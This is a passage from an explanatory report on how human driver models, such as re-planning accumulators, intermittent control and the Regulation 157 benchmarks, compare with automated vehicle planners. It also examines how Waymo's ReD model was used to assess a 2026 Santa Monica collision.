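| *FactorDrive* | 3,460 ms | Not broken down |

At 17.9 metres per second (40 miles per hour), a car covers 1.6 metres in 91 milliseconds and 62 metres in 3.46 seconds. The time *FactorDrive* needs also varies from scene to scene, possibly because some scenes require longer reasoning. Drivers react faster in urgent conflicts, whereas a reasoning planner could take longer if the conflict is complicated. *SlackDrive* (2026) handles variable delay by setting a computing budget at each step according to how busy the processor is, so the planner computes less when time is short.

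These times cover the model's computation alone. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured end-to-end delay on a real vehicle, which includes the time for data to reach the model and for the plan to reach the controls. DriveVA, the planner with the highest score, had a median computing time within a 1.2-second deadline, but the 95th percentile of its end-to-end delay exceeded it. Computing time alone can therefore show that a planner is too slow, but not that it is fast enough.

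The number of plans per second is also a poor measure of delay. He and colleagues tested a vehicle that receives ten scans a second but takes half a second to go from perception to decision, so about five newer scans arrive before each decision is ready. *GridDriver* processes the next image while still planning for the current one, which produces more plans per second but doesn't make each plan more up to date.

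*DrivingBench* (2026) put general-purpose AI models in control of a Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they computed. The median time to a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra, 5.4 for OpenAI's Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Anthropic's Fable. The models could replace a command that was still running, but Astra did so in only 4 of 30 cases and Sol in 1 of 6, while Grok and Fable never did. These systems are closer to a driver who keeps to a plan than to a controller that re-plans at every step, but only because they take so long to compute.

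### The two designs compared

| | Re-planning model of a driver | Always-replanning controller |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a new plan | Accumulated surprise reaches the threshold | The next control step |
| Between plans | The driver carries out the old plan and adds one action at its end | One command, sometimes with a separate controller that follows the planned path |
| Sensitivity to noise | A single odd observation adds little to the total | Any error in measurement can change the plan |
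| Consistency | The same plan for many steps, then an abrupt change | Usually small changes, but plans of similar cost can alternate |
| Computing cost | A full search only now and then | A full search at every step |
| Purpose | Reproduce when and how people react | Drive safely and smoothly |

The main weakness of re-planning at every step is that the controller can alternate between plans. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left at a cost of 100 or on the right at a cost of 101, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 at every step. A controller that always takes the plan with the lower estimated cost would change sides at about half of all steps, and the vehicle would head for the obstacle. *Intermittent Active Inference* (Klar, Stein and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning by Honda and colleagues about such oscillation, which is worst when the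 planner draws its candidates at random and many routes are open.

The threshold reduces this problem in the re-planning model but doesn't eliminate it, because successive full re-plans can still differ considerably. The threshold saves only the computing time spent on search, which would be small for a learned planner. Cutting *Vault*'s candidate paths from 1,024 to 64, for example, saves less than 9 of its 91 milliseconds of computing time.

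### Why "always" is a simplification

Engineers can keep successive plans consistent in several ways. One is a warm start, in which the search begins from the previous plan, shifted by one step, instead of from scratch. Klar and colleagues note that this reduces computing time and the variation between plans.

Another way is to penalize changes to the plan. With a penalty of 20 for switching sides in the example above, the controller changes sides at fewer than one step in 250, but it also stays on the left when the right becomes better by 15. The penalty acts partly like a re-planning threshold, although the controller still searches at every step.

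Older designs often separated planning a path from following it. In *Model Predictive Trajectory Optimization and Tracking for On-Road Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Paden and Ozguner (2018) first optimise a path and then have a feedback controller track it, so the vehicle can correct small errors without re-planning. They tested this in a simulated evasive manoeuvre. The simulated driver of Schumann and colleagues has no such tracking controller.

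Event-triggered control is the engineering method most similar to the re-planning model. In *Event-Triggered Model Predictive Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the controller runs a new optimisation only when a trigger condition is met. The most common condition is that the measured state differs from the predicted one by more than a set amount. The paper replaces this fixed limit with a trigger learned by trial and error, which performed better in simulation. Event triggering is meant to save computation, but the vehicle still has to monitor its own state. In *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025), for example, the error returns to zero at each trigger, although the controller has to keep collecting the state and the error in between.

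Klar and colleagues used active inference to compare re-planning at every step with re-planning only when triggered, though they simulated a computer user moving a mouse cursor instead of a driver. Their baseline agent re-plans at every 0.02-second step, choosing among 1,000 random plans. Other agents keep their plan until a trigger fires. One trigger fires when the agent's belief has moved too far from what it predicted while planning, and the other when the rest of the plan looks worse than it did when the plan was made.

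| Agent | Planning phases per trial | Computing time per trial | Time on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-plans at every step | 100 | 49.8 s | 76.4% |
| Belief trigger | 28 to 65, depending on the limit | 26.1 to 38.0 s | About the same; 74 to 75% at the highest limits |
| Worse-than-expected trigger | 64 | 42.6 s | 75.4% |

Each agent made 120 runs, and none of the intermittent agents performed significantly worse than the baseline. The worse-than-expected trigger saves a modest amount of time because the agent has to re-evaluate the rest of its plan at every step. With few candidate plans, that evaluation takes more time than it saves. With 5,000 candidates, the baseline needed 185.9 seconds per trial, compared with 137.6 for this trigger and 83.6 for the belief trigger.

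The re-planning model of Schumann and colleagues compares the current plan with a perfect one, while the worse-than-expected trigger of Klar and colleagues compares it with what the agent expected when it chose the plan. When a driver brakes hard to avoid a crash, the intended loss of speed keeps adding evidence against the plan in the re-planning model, but it would not trigger a new plan under the other rule unless braking went worse than predicted. However, an agent using the worse-than-expected trigger can keep a poor plan for as long as it turns out no worse than expected, even when a much better one has become available.

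### A limit on the error now or on the total

All these engineering triggers depend on the error at one moment, whereas the re-planning model adds up the error over time. The table applies both rules to a vehicle's distance from its planned path, measured every 0.1 seconds. The momentary rule triggers re-planning when the error reaches 0.5 metres, and the accumulating rule does so when the sum of each error multiplied by 0.1 seconds reaches 0.3 metre-seconds. Both thresholds are illustrative.

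| Error | Momentary limit | Accumulated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One false reading of 0.8 m | Re-plans at once | Does not re-plan |
| Constant 0.2 m | Never re-plans | Re-plans after 1.5 s |
| Sudden jump to 2 m that lasts | Re-plans at once | Re-plans on the second step |
| Growing by 0.5 m every second | Re-plans after 1.0 s | Re-plans after about 1.1 s |

The accumulating rule does not respond to a brief error but eventually responds to a small one that persists. When the error grows steadily, the two rules are almost indistinguishable, so the timing of a single reaction is seldom enough to tell them apart.

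The momentary rule keeps the error below a known value while the old plan is in force, apart from what builds up within one step. Engineers can use this bound to prove that the vehicle remains stable. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* gives a proof of this kind. The accumulating rule sets no bound on the error. In the third row, the vehicle is 2 metres off its path and the rule still requires another reading before re-planning.

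An engineer can guard against false readings without accumulation, for example by filtering the measurements before applying the limit. Accumulation in the re-planning model therefore has to be justified by how people behave, and the most direct evidence on steering comes from research on human control.

### People as intermittent controllers

In 1947, Tustin published recordings of an operator who aimed a gun turret by moving the handle in short steps and holding it still much of the time. Models of intermittent control describe this kind of behaviour. *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram, 2014) sets out a version in which a person watches continuously but acts on what they see only at certain moments, typically when the difference between the predicted and observed states crosses a limit. Between these moments, the person carries out a movement planned in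 advance using an internal model of their body and the object they are controlling.

The model includes a delay in the nervous system and a predictor that makes up for it by calculating where things will be when the command takes effect. It can also include a minimum interval between corrections. If the threshold for making a correction is very low compared with the disturbances, each correction follows as soon as this interval has passed, and the person behaves like a controller that acts at fixed intervals. A controller that re-plans at every step is therefore one end of a range that also includes event-triggered designs. Gawthrop and colleagues also make observation intermittent, because people perform well even when their view is repeatedly blocked.

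A movement prepared in advance can be only as accurate as the model used to plan it. In *Effects of model inaccuracies on reaching movements with intermittent control*, Gindin, Benyamini and Zacksenhouse (2019) therefore hold that any theory of intermittent control must explain how people move when their model is inaccurate, as when they lift an unexpectedly light load.

*Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (Markkula, Boer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the error limit with an accumulator. Its theory covers both steering and braking, and treats driving as a series of small decisions. When the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold, the driver makes one quick adjustment, sized to the error, and predicts how the error will shrink as the car responds. Only the difference from this prediction then counts as new evidence, so the driver does not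 keep correcting an error that is already shrinking. For example, a driver who turns the wheel by 2 degrees to correct a drift might expect the error left after half a second to be equivalent to 1 degree of steering. If the observed error is equivalent to 1.2 degrees, only the extra 0.2 counts.

In one study, researchers fitted an accumulator model and a noisy limit model to about 30 minutes of lane keeping by 15 drivers in a simulator. The models had to reproduce the size of the steering adjustments and the time between them. The accumulator fit better, with a chi-square of 451 against 593 (lower is better), although the limit model had one more free parameter. The limit model made most of its adjustments just after the minimum interval, whereas the drivers' intervals were more spread out. It also failed to produce large adjustments after long waits.

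The comparison is approximate, since Markkula and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all drivers and tested only one kind of limit model. The evidence for the prediction part is weaker, because it improved the account of how large the adjustments were, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Markkula and colleagues also say that the reset of the accumulator after each adjustment, an assumption the re-planning model shares, still needs testing.

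Later work supports the view of steering as a series of steps. *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path* describes people steering through curves with occasional small corrections, after looking at the road to judge whether one is needed. But an adjustment of a degree or two is a much smaller decision than discarding a 6-second plan. A driver could do both, correcting small errors with quick adjustments and re-planning fully only when these no longer suffice. Nobody has yet combined the two accumulators in one model and tested it on a conflict.

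### Is the human delay a limit or a strategy?

The delay may occur because the brain can't respond any faster. When two signals follow each other closely, people respond late to the second, an effect known as the psychological refractory period. *Interfacing sensory input with motor output* links this effect to response selection, and argues that a single channel selects responses one at a time. If so, a driver who has just committed to a manoeuvre would briefly be unable to start choosing another, even when the need is clear.

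*Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* calls intermittent control the right engineering solution whenever a controller must carry out a slow computation while acting. The reaction-time data are consistent with drivers having such a limit on computing speed, because the formula for attentive drivers never gives less than 0.63 seconds, however urgent the conflict. That minimum includes the time taken to move the foot and for the brakes to act, so it is an upper estimate of the brain's contribution.

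The other interpretation is that waiting between corrections helps. Loram, Van De Kamp and colleagues (2014), in *Does the motor system need intermittent control?*, argue that intermittent control gives advantages for survival and performance. Continuous correction based on old information can increase the error. Suppose a driver moves back towards the middle of the lane at a speed of K times the sideways error they saw half a second ago. If K is above about 0.7 per second, the car overshoots the middle, and above about 3.1 per second each swing is larger than the last. *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task* treats intermittent control as the body's way to perform fast tasks with slow nerves without this instability. A predictor would also prevent it, but only if the driver's model of the car is accurate.

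In a conflict, waiting can also reveal which way out is safe, as the simulations without the threshold illustrated. Suppose a driver who swerves now has a 40 per cent chance of picking the wrong side and crashing. Waiting one second would cut that chance to 10 per cent, but a swerve to the correct side would then fail with probability m for lack of room. The risk of a crash is 0.4 now and 0.1 + 0.9m a second later, so waiting is better if m is below one third.

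A driver behind a braking car should brake immediately, so waiting provides no useful information and only uses up distance. If human delays were purely strategic, they should almost vanish in this situation. In the re-planning model they persist, because even when a collision is certain, the accumulated evidence takes time to reach the threshold. Uncertainty lengthens the delay, but the model does not include an estimate of whether the extra time will be informative.

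A limit on response selection and a strategy may each explain part of the delay. Reaction times of about four seconds to an oncoming car are too long to be explained by such a limit alone, and much of that time passes while the car's path is still ambiguous. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how soon the right way out becomes clear while keeping the time to collision the same. Making the way out clear earlier would shorten the delay if it came from a strategy, but not if it came purely from a limit.

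### A different purpose

An automated vehicle doesn't need to copy the threshold to get the useful part of the delay. Its controller can keep re-planning and still hold its options open, for example by slowing a little without stopping. It should avoid stopping because steering can be slower from standstill. In the test with the Corolla, the steering took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn of the wheel from standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

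Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver is meant to crash where people crash. A re-planning threshold tuned to reproduce those crashes would add to an automated vehicle's sensing, computing and braking delays, even in conflicts where the right response is obvious.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) applies the same theory, active inference, to make a vehicle safer as it approaches a parked obstacle that may hide a pedestrian. Like the simulated driver, the controller represents its belief with particles and ranks plans by expected free energy. But it has no accumulator, and it carries out the first action of its plan, then searches for a new plan at the next step. In simulation, it collided significantly less often than rule-based and learned controllers.

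The simulated driver expects others to follow the rules, whereas Chen and colleagues' controller also plans for unlikely behaviour. It gives a small fraction of the particles an abnormal movement, such as a pedestrian suddenly surging forward, turning back or freezing, so that every plan has to allow for it. It uses these particles only for planning and keeps them out of its belief about what is actually there.

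## The model as a yardstick for automated vehicles

Some conflicts leave too little time for any driver to avoid a collision, so a collision alone does not show that an automated vehicle drove badly. Developers and regulators therefore ask whether an attentive person in the same situation would have avoided it. They use a simulated driver to answer this, because they cannot test a real one in a past event.

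How an automated vehicle compares with a human driver can decide whether it may go on the road. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). On 28 July the United Nations (2026) still listed the text as a draft regulation, number 185. The older UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a similar standard and includes two driver models as guidance for applying it.

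A simulated driver that reacts too slowly makes the test too easy for the automated vehicle, because crashes that a person would have avoided look unavoidable. One that reacts too early requires the vehicle to do better than any real driver could.

### Replaying a conflict with a different driver

The comparison usually takes five steps:

1. Reconstruct the paths of the vehicle and the other road users from sensor data or video.
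2. Delete the vehicle's evasive manoeuvre, so that it carries on at its earlier speed.
3. Put the simulated driver in control and let it brake or steer when the model triggers a response.
4. Repeat the run many times if the model contains random elements.
5. Compare how often the simulated driver crashes, and at what speed, with what the vehicle did.

Suppose an automated vehicle avoids a crash in a conflict where the simulated driver avoids it in 40 per cent of runs. The vehicle may have been lucky. But over 100 such conflicts, the simulated driver would avoid about 40 crashes, and a vehicle that avoided 70 would clearly be better.

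The second step also involves an implicit choice about the starting speed. If the vehicle was going too fast before the conflict began, the simulated driver starts at the same speed, and the comparison covers only the last seconds.

### What each benchmark represents

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, write that the two models in Regulation 157 are meant to separate preventable from unpreventable events. The models cover a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes.

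The competent and careful driver model has fixed delays. In a cut-in, the simulated driver does not react until a car in the next lane drifts more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. Deceleration then rises to 7.6 metres per second squared within 0.6 seconds.

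Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide, cars are 1.8 metres wide, and each car starts in the middle of its lane. If the other car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 0.1 metres over the line when the simulated driver brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over the line and overlaps the driver's path by 0.4 metres. The delay is 1.15 seconds in both cases, although the second is far more urgent.

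The fuzzy safety model predicts where both cars will go and computes two risk scores between 0 and 1, one for careless driving and one for an imminent crash. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to 4 metres per second squared, so a first score of 0.5 gives 2. When the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6.

Regulation 157 also contains a rule for cut-ins that needs no simulated driver. In the text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for it, the system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and time-to-collision exceeds

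closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. The first term is the time-to-collision needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second leaves 0.35 seconds for a delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, of which the delay uses 3.5 metres and the braking 8.3.

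Waymo uses two benchmarks of its own. NIEON, which grew out of the surprise-based work of Engström and colleagues, estimates when an attentive driver would react. Waymo uses ReD (Reference Driver) to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. ReD is the re-planning model of Schumann and colleagues, which Waymo announced under that name in June 2026.

| Benchmark | What starts the response | What the driver can do | Main omissions |
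|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver model | Sideways position, then a fixed delay | Brake hard | Urgency, steering |
| Fuzzy safety model | Predicted collision path | Brake in proportion to risk | Urgency, steering |
| NIEON | Surprise, and how fast the evidence grows | Nothing by itself; it gives the time of the reaction | Choice and strength of the manoeuvre |
| ReD | Accumulated surprise at the current plan | Brake, swerve or both, and re-plan | Reactions of other road users, differences between drivers |

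NIEON gives only a response time, whereas ReD produces the whole manoeuvre. To calculate an impact speed with NIEON, an analyst must also assume how hard the driver brakes.

Waymo also presents ReD as fully automated, without hand-coded rules or human annotations, and therefore suitable for thousands of scenarios. ReD does avoid the annotations that NIEON's formula needed. But Schumann and colleagues wrote separate traffic rules for each of their three conflicts. They say a general version is feasible, but they did not pursue it, to save computation. Either Waymo has extended the published model or someone still has to supply the rules for each type of scenario.

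### The regulation's drivers in real cut-ins

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested the two Regulation 157 models on real cut-in conflicts from SHRP2, a set of American recordings of everyday driving. Of 685 such events, an earlier project had reviewed 209 and kept 51. Its exclusions included events with distracted drivers, drivers who steered instead of braking, and slow traffic jams. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video did not allow a precise reconstruction. The remaining 38 were all near-crashes.

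The researchers marked the other car's position by hand in the video and corrected the distances with radar where possible. They then removed the human driver's braking from the moment deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared, held the speed constant and let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
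|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked earlier than the human | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. The fuzzy safety model braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy safety model may be too careful.

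The crash count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the events were selected as near-crashes and so the human drivers' count was zero by definition. A model that copied human drivers perfectly, including their chance variation, would also crash in some of these events. Selection does not explain the late braking as easily, because near-crash data already over-represent drivers who reacted late, and the competent and careful driver model braked even later.

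The same selection exaggerates the other model's caution but doesn't fully explain the result. Mattas and colleagues had run the model on ordinary motorway traffic, where it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as sideways speed, and checking benchmark models against crashes as well as near-crashes. They also suggest considering NIEON. Their study had public and industry funding, and Volvo paid for part of Markkula's work. The study gives no results for NIEON or ReD on the same 38 events. Schumann and colleagues tested their model on three conflicts, none of which was a cut-in.

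### Rival models

Other simulated drivers include BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model and driveBOT, a commercial product. The Dutch research organisation TNO offers another set in *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), and includes politeness, travel time and local driving habits among the things an automated vehicle has to get right.

Very little comparison between the models is possible. Schumann and colleagues did not run BMW's model or driveBOT on their three conflicts, and Olleja and colleagues tested only the two models in the regulation. Ranking the models would require running each one on the same reconstructed events from the same starting moment, with its developer's parameter values. Two models could have the same average reaction times and still give different predictions for a particular crash.

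### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, gives a preliminary account. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 miles per hour (27 kilometres per hour). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

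Waymo did use a driver model to describe the event. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company reports that its vehicle slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model," a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo did not name the model. It is more likely to be NIEON than ReD, because NIEON represents an attentive driver by definition and the journal article on ReD did not appear until June.

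The three speeds allow a rough check of Waymo's claim. If both the vehicle and the simulated human brake at a constant 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2 metres. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers the 2-metre difference in 0.26 seconds. The claim therefore implies that Waymo's vehicle began to brake about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have.

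That is plausible for a system that detects a pedestrian at once. But the speeds alone do not determine either reaction time. The published figures fit a human reaction time of 0.63 seconds, the minimum in Engström and colleagues' formula, as well as they fit one of 1 second. The first would put the vehicle's delay at 0.37 seconds and the child about 6 metres away when she came into view. The second would give 0.74 seconds and nearly 9 metres.

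The impact speed is also very sensitive to the simulated human's reaction time:

| Human starts braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s later than Waymo's figure implies | 16 mph |
| As Waymo's figure implies | 14 mph |
| 0.1 s earlier | 12 mph |
| 0.2 s earlier | 9 mph |
| 0.33 s earlier | No contact |

Attentive drivers' reaction times differ by more than a third of a second. The single figure of 14 miles per hour therefore represents outcomes ranging from no braking at all to a full stop. Waymo did not publish this range or the share of simulated drivers who would have stopped.

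The point of impact gives the claim some support. The girl was crossing from the vehicle's left and had almost cleared its path. The simulated human brakes later, so it reaches her about 0.2 seconds sooner, when she is further to the left and in front of the car. Most attentive drivers approaching at 17 miles per hour would probably have hit her too, and at a higher speed. A benchmark that records only whether a crash happens, as the Regulation 157 models do, would give the vehicle and the human the same score.

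Outsiders could confirm little of this. The NTSB's account supports the figure of 17 miles per hour but gives no impact speed and no comparison with a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, does not mention a driver model in the document that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It later asked Waymo for every analysis and simulation of the event, along with the findings, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Even with the model's code, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the child's position over time, the human's reaction time and the assumed braking.

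NHTSA is asking whether the vehicle was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. The model is used to answer a different question. The speed limit at the spot was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. If the vehicle had approached at 15 miles per hour and the child had come into view at the same distance, the same delay and braking would have stopped it between 0.7 and 1 metre short of her. The simulated human would still have hit her, at 8 or 9 miles per hour.

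Approaching 2 miles per hour slower thus helps the simulated human about as much as reacting 0.2 seconds sooner. A benchmark in which the simulated driver takes over at 17 miles per hour cannot show whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed. Waymo says that ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. In the published settings, though, the simulated driver is set to prefer its starting speed. To answer NHTSA's question, an analyst would have to change that preference or begin the simulation well before the child appeared.

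### A developer that writes its own benchmark

Four of the seven people who wrote the article behind ReD, including the corresponding author, work for Waymo, which uses the result to judge its own vehicles. Waymo researchers also co-wrote the Leeds simulator study that supplied the human data for the oncoming car. Waymo has a clear interest in the result, since a slower simulated driver makes its vehicles look better.

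That interest could have an effect, because Schumann and colleagues set the accumulation rate by hand, and whoever applies the model chooses where the replay starts and which traffic rules the simulated driver relies on. This does not show that the model is biased, and not all of its errors favour Waymo. The slow reactions at short time gaps do, but the slightly low crash rate at the junction does not.

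Waymo first replies that the work has been peer reviewed. Reviewers for *Nature Communications* could judge the method and its fit to the human data, but they did not review the choices Waymo makes when it applies the model to a particular collision, and the Santa Monica figure depends on those choices. Waymo also quotes Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, calling the work a tour de force. Friston is well placed to judge the use of the theory, but his praise does not concern whether the simulated driver is a fair standard for a car.

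The second reply is stronger. Waymo has released the research code under a licence for non-commercial use, which covers teaching, research and benchmarking in scientific publications. A university group can therefore change the accumulation rate and see how many verdicts change, or run ReD on the SHRP2 cut-ins. A rival manufacturer could not use the code under this licence to test its own vehicles for sale. The code also does not include the recordings of Waymo's own conflicts.

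Another objection is that Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to reproduce what ordinary participants did, whereas Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, defines "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as having excellent driving skill, which shows best in critical situations. An average driver is not enough by those definitions, and the survey warns that a less skilled driver's performance in a critical situation could be an unsatisfactory reference.

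In Waymo's favour, the participants were sober volunteers in a simulator, so a model fitted to them leaves out many of the drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers who cause crashes. The average attentive driver is already a higher standard than the average driver. But if the benchmark is meant to represent a good driver, someone has to decide how good, for example by using the reaction time that only the quickest quarter of attentive drivers achieve. Schumann and colleagues did not choose a level, because their purpose did not require it.

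The model's reaction times also vary less than people's, which distorts the comparison in a way that depends on the conflict. For example, people and the model might both react after 1.2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds for people and 0.2 for the model.

| Latest reaction that avoids the crash | People who avoid it | Model runs that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 31% | 16% |
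| 1.6 s | 84% | 98% |

In the harder conflict, the model makes the crash look less preventable than it is, so it sets too lenient a standard for the automated vehicle. In the easier conflict, the standard is too strict. These errors might partly cancel over a large set of conflicts, but not when judging a single crash.

Another problem with replaying a recorded event is that the other road users repeat what they originally did. Suppose a driver cuts in front of an automated vehicle, notices it braking and swerves back. In the replay, the driver swerves back whatever the simulated human does, so the simulated human benefits from a reaction to the automated vehicle's braking. Olleja and colleagues used the same method, and the published simulations of ReD have the same limitation. The limitation matters little when the other person never saw the vehicle, but more at junctions and in merging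 traffic, where drivers adjust to each other.

Waymo's third reply is that it is working with researchers, regulators and standards bodies such as SAE to agree on how to use such models. A standard could settle choices that each developer now makes alone, such as when the replay starts, how hard the driver brakes and which percentile of drivers counts as competent. Waymo does not announce a finished standard.

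The new UN rules may leave those choices open. The United Kingdom suggested on 31 May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the level of a competent and careful driver. They could use a reference driver or a different approach based on behaviour. The proposal is listed as *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations. A fuller guidance text on the site adds that no single approach is presumed better. Another proposal there, *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. A manufacturer could then choose its own yardstick instead of the fixed-delay driver, provided it can explain the choice.
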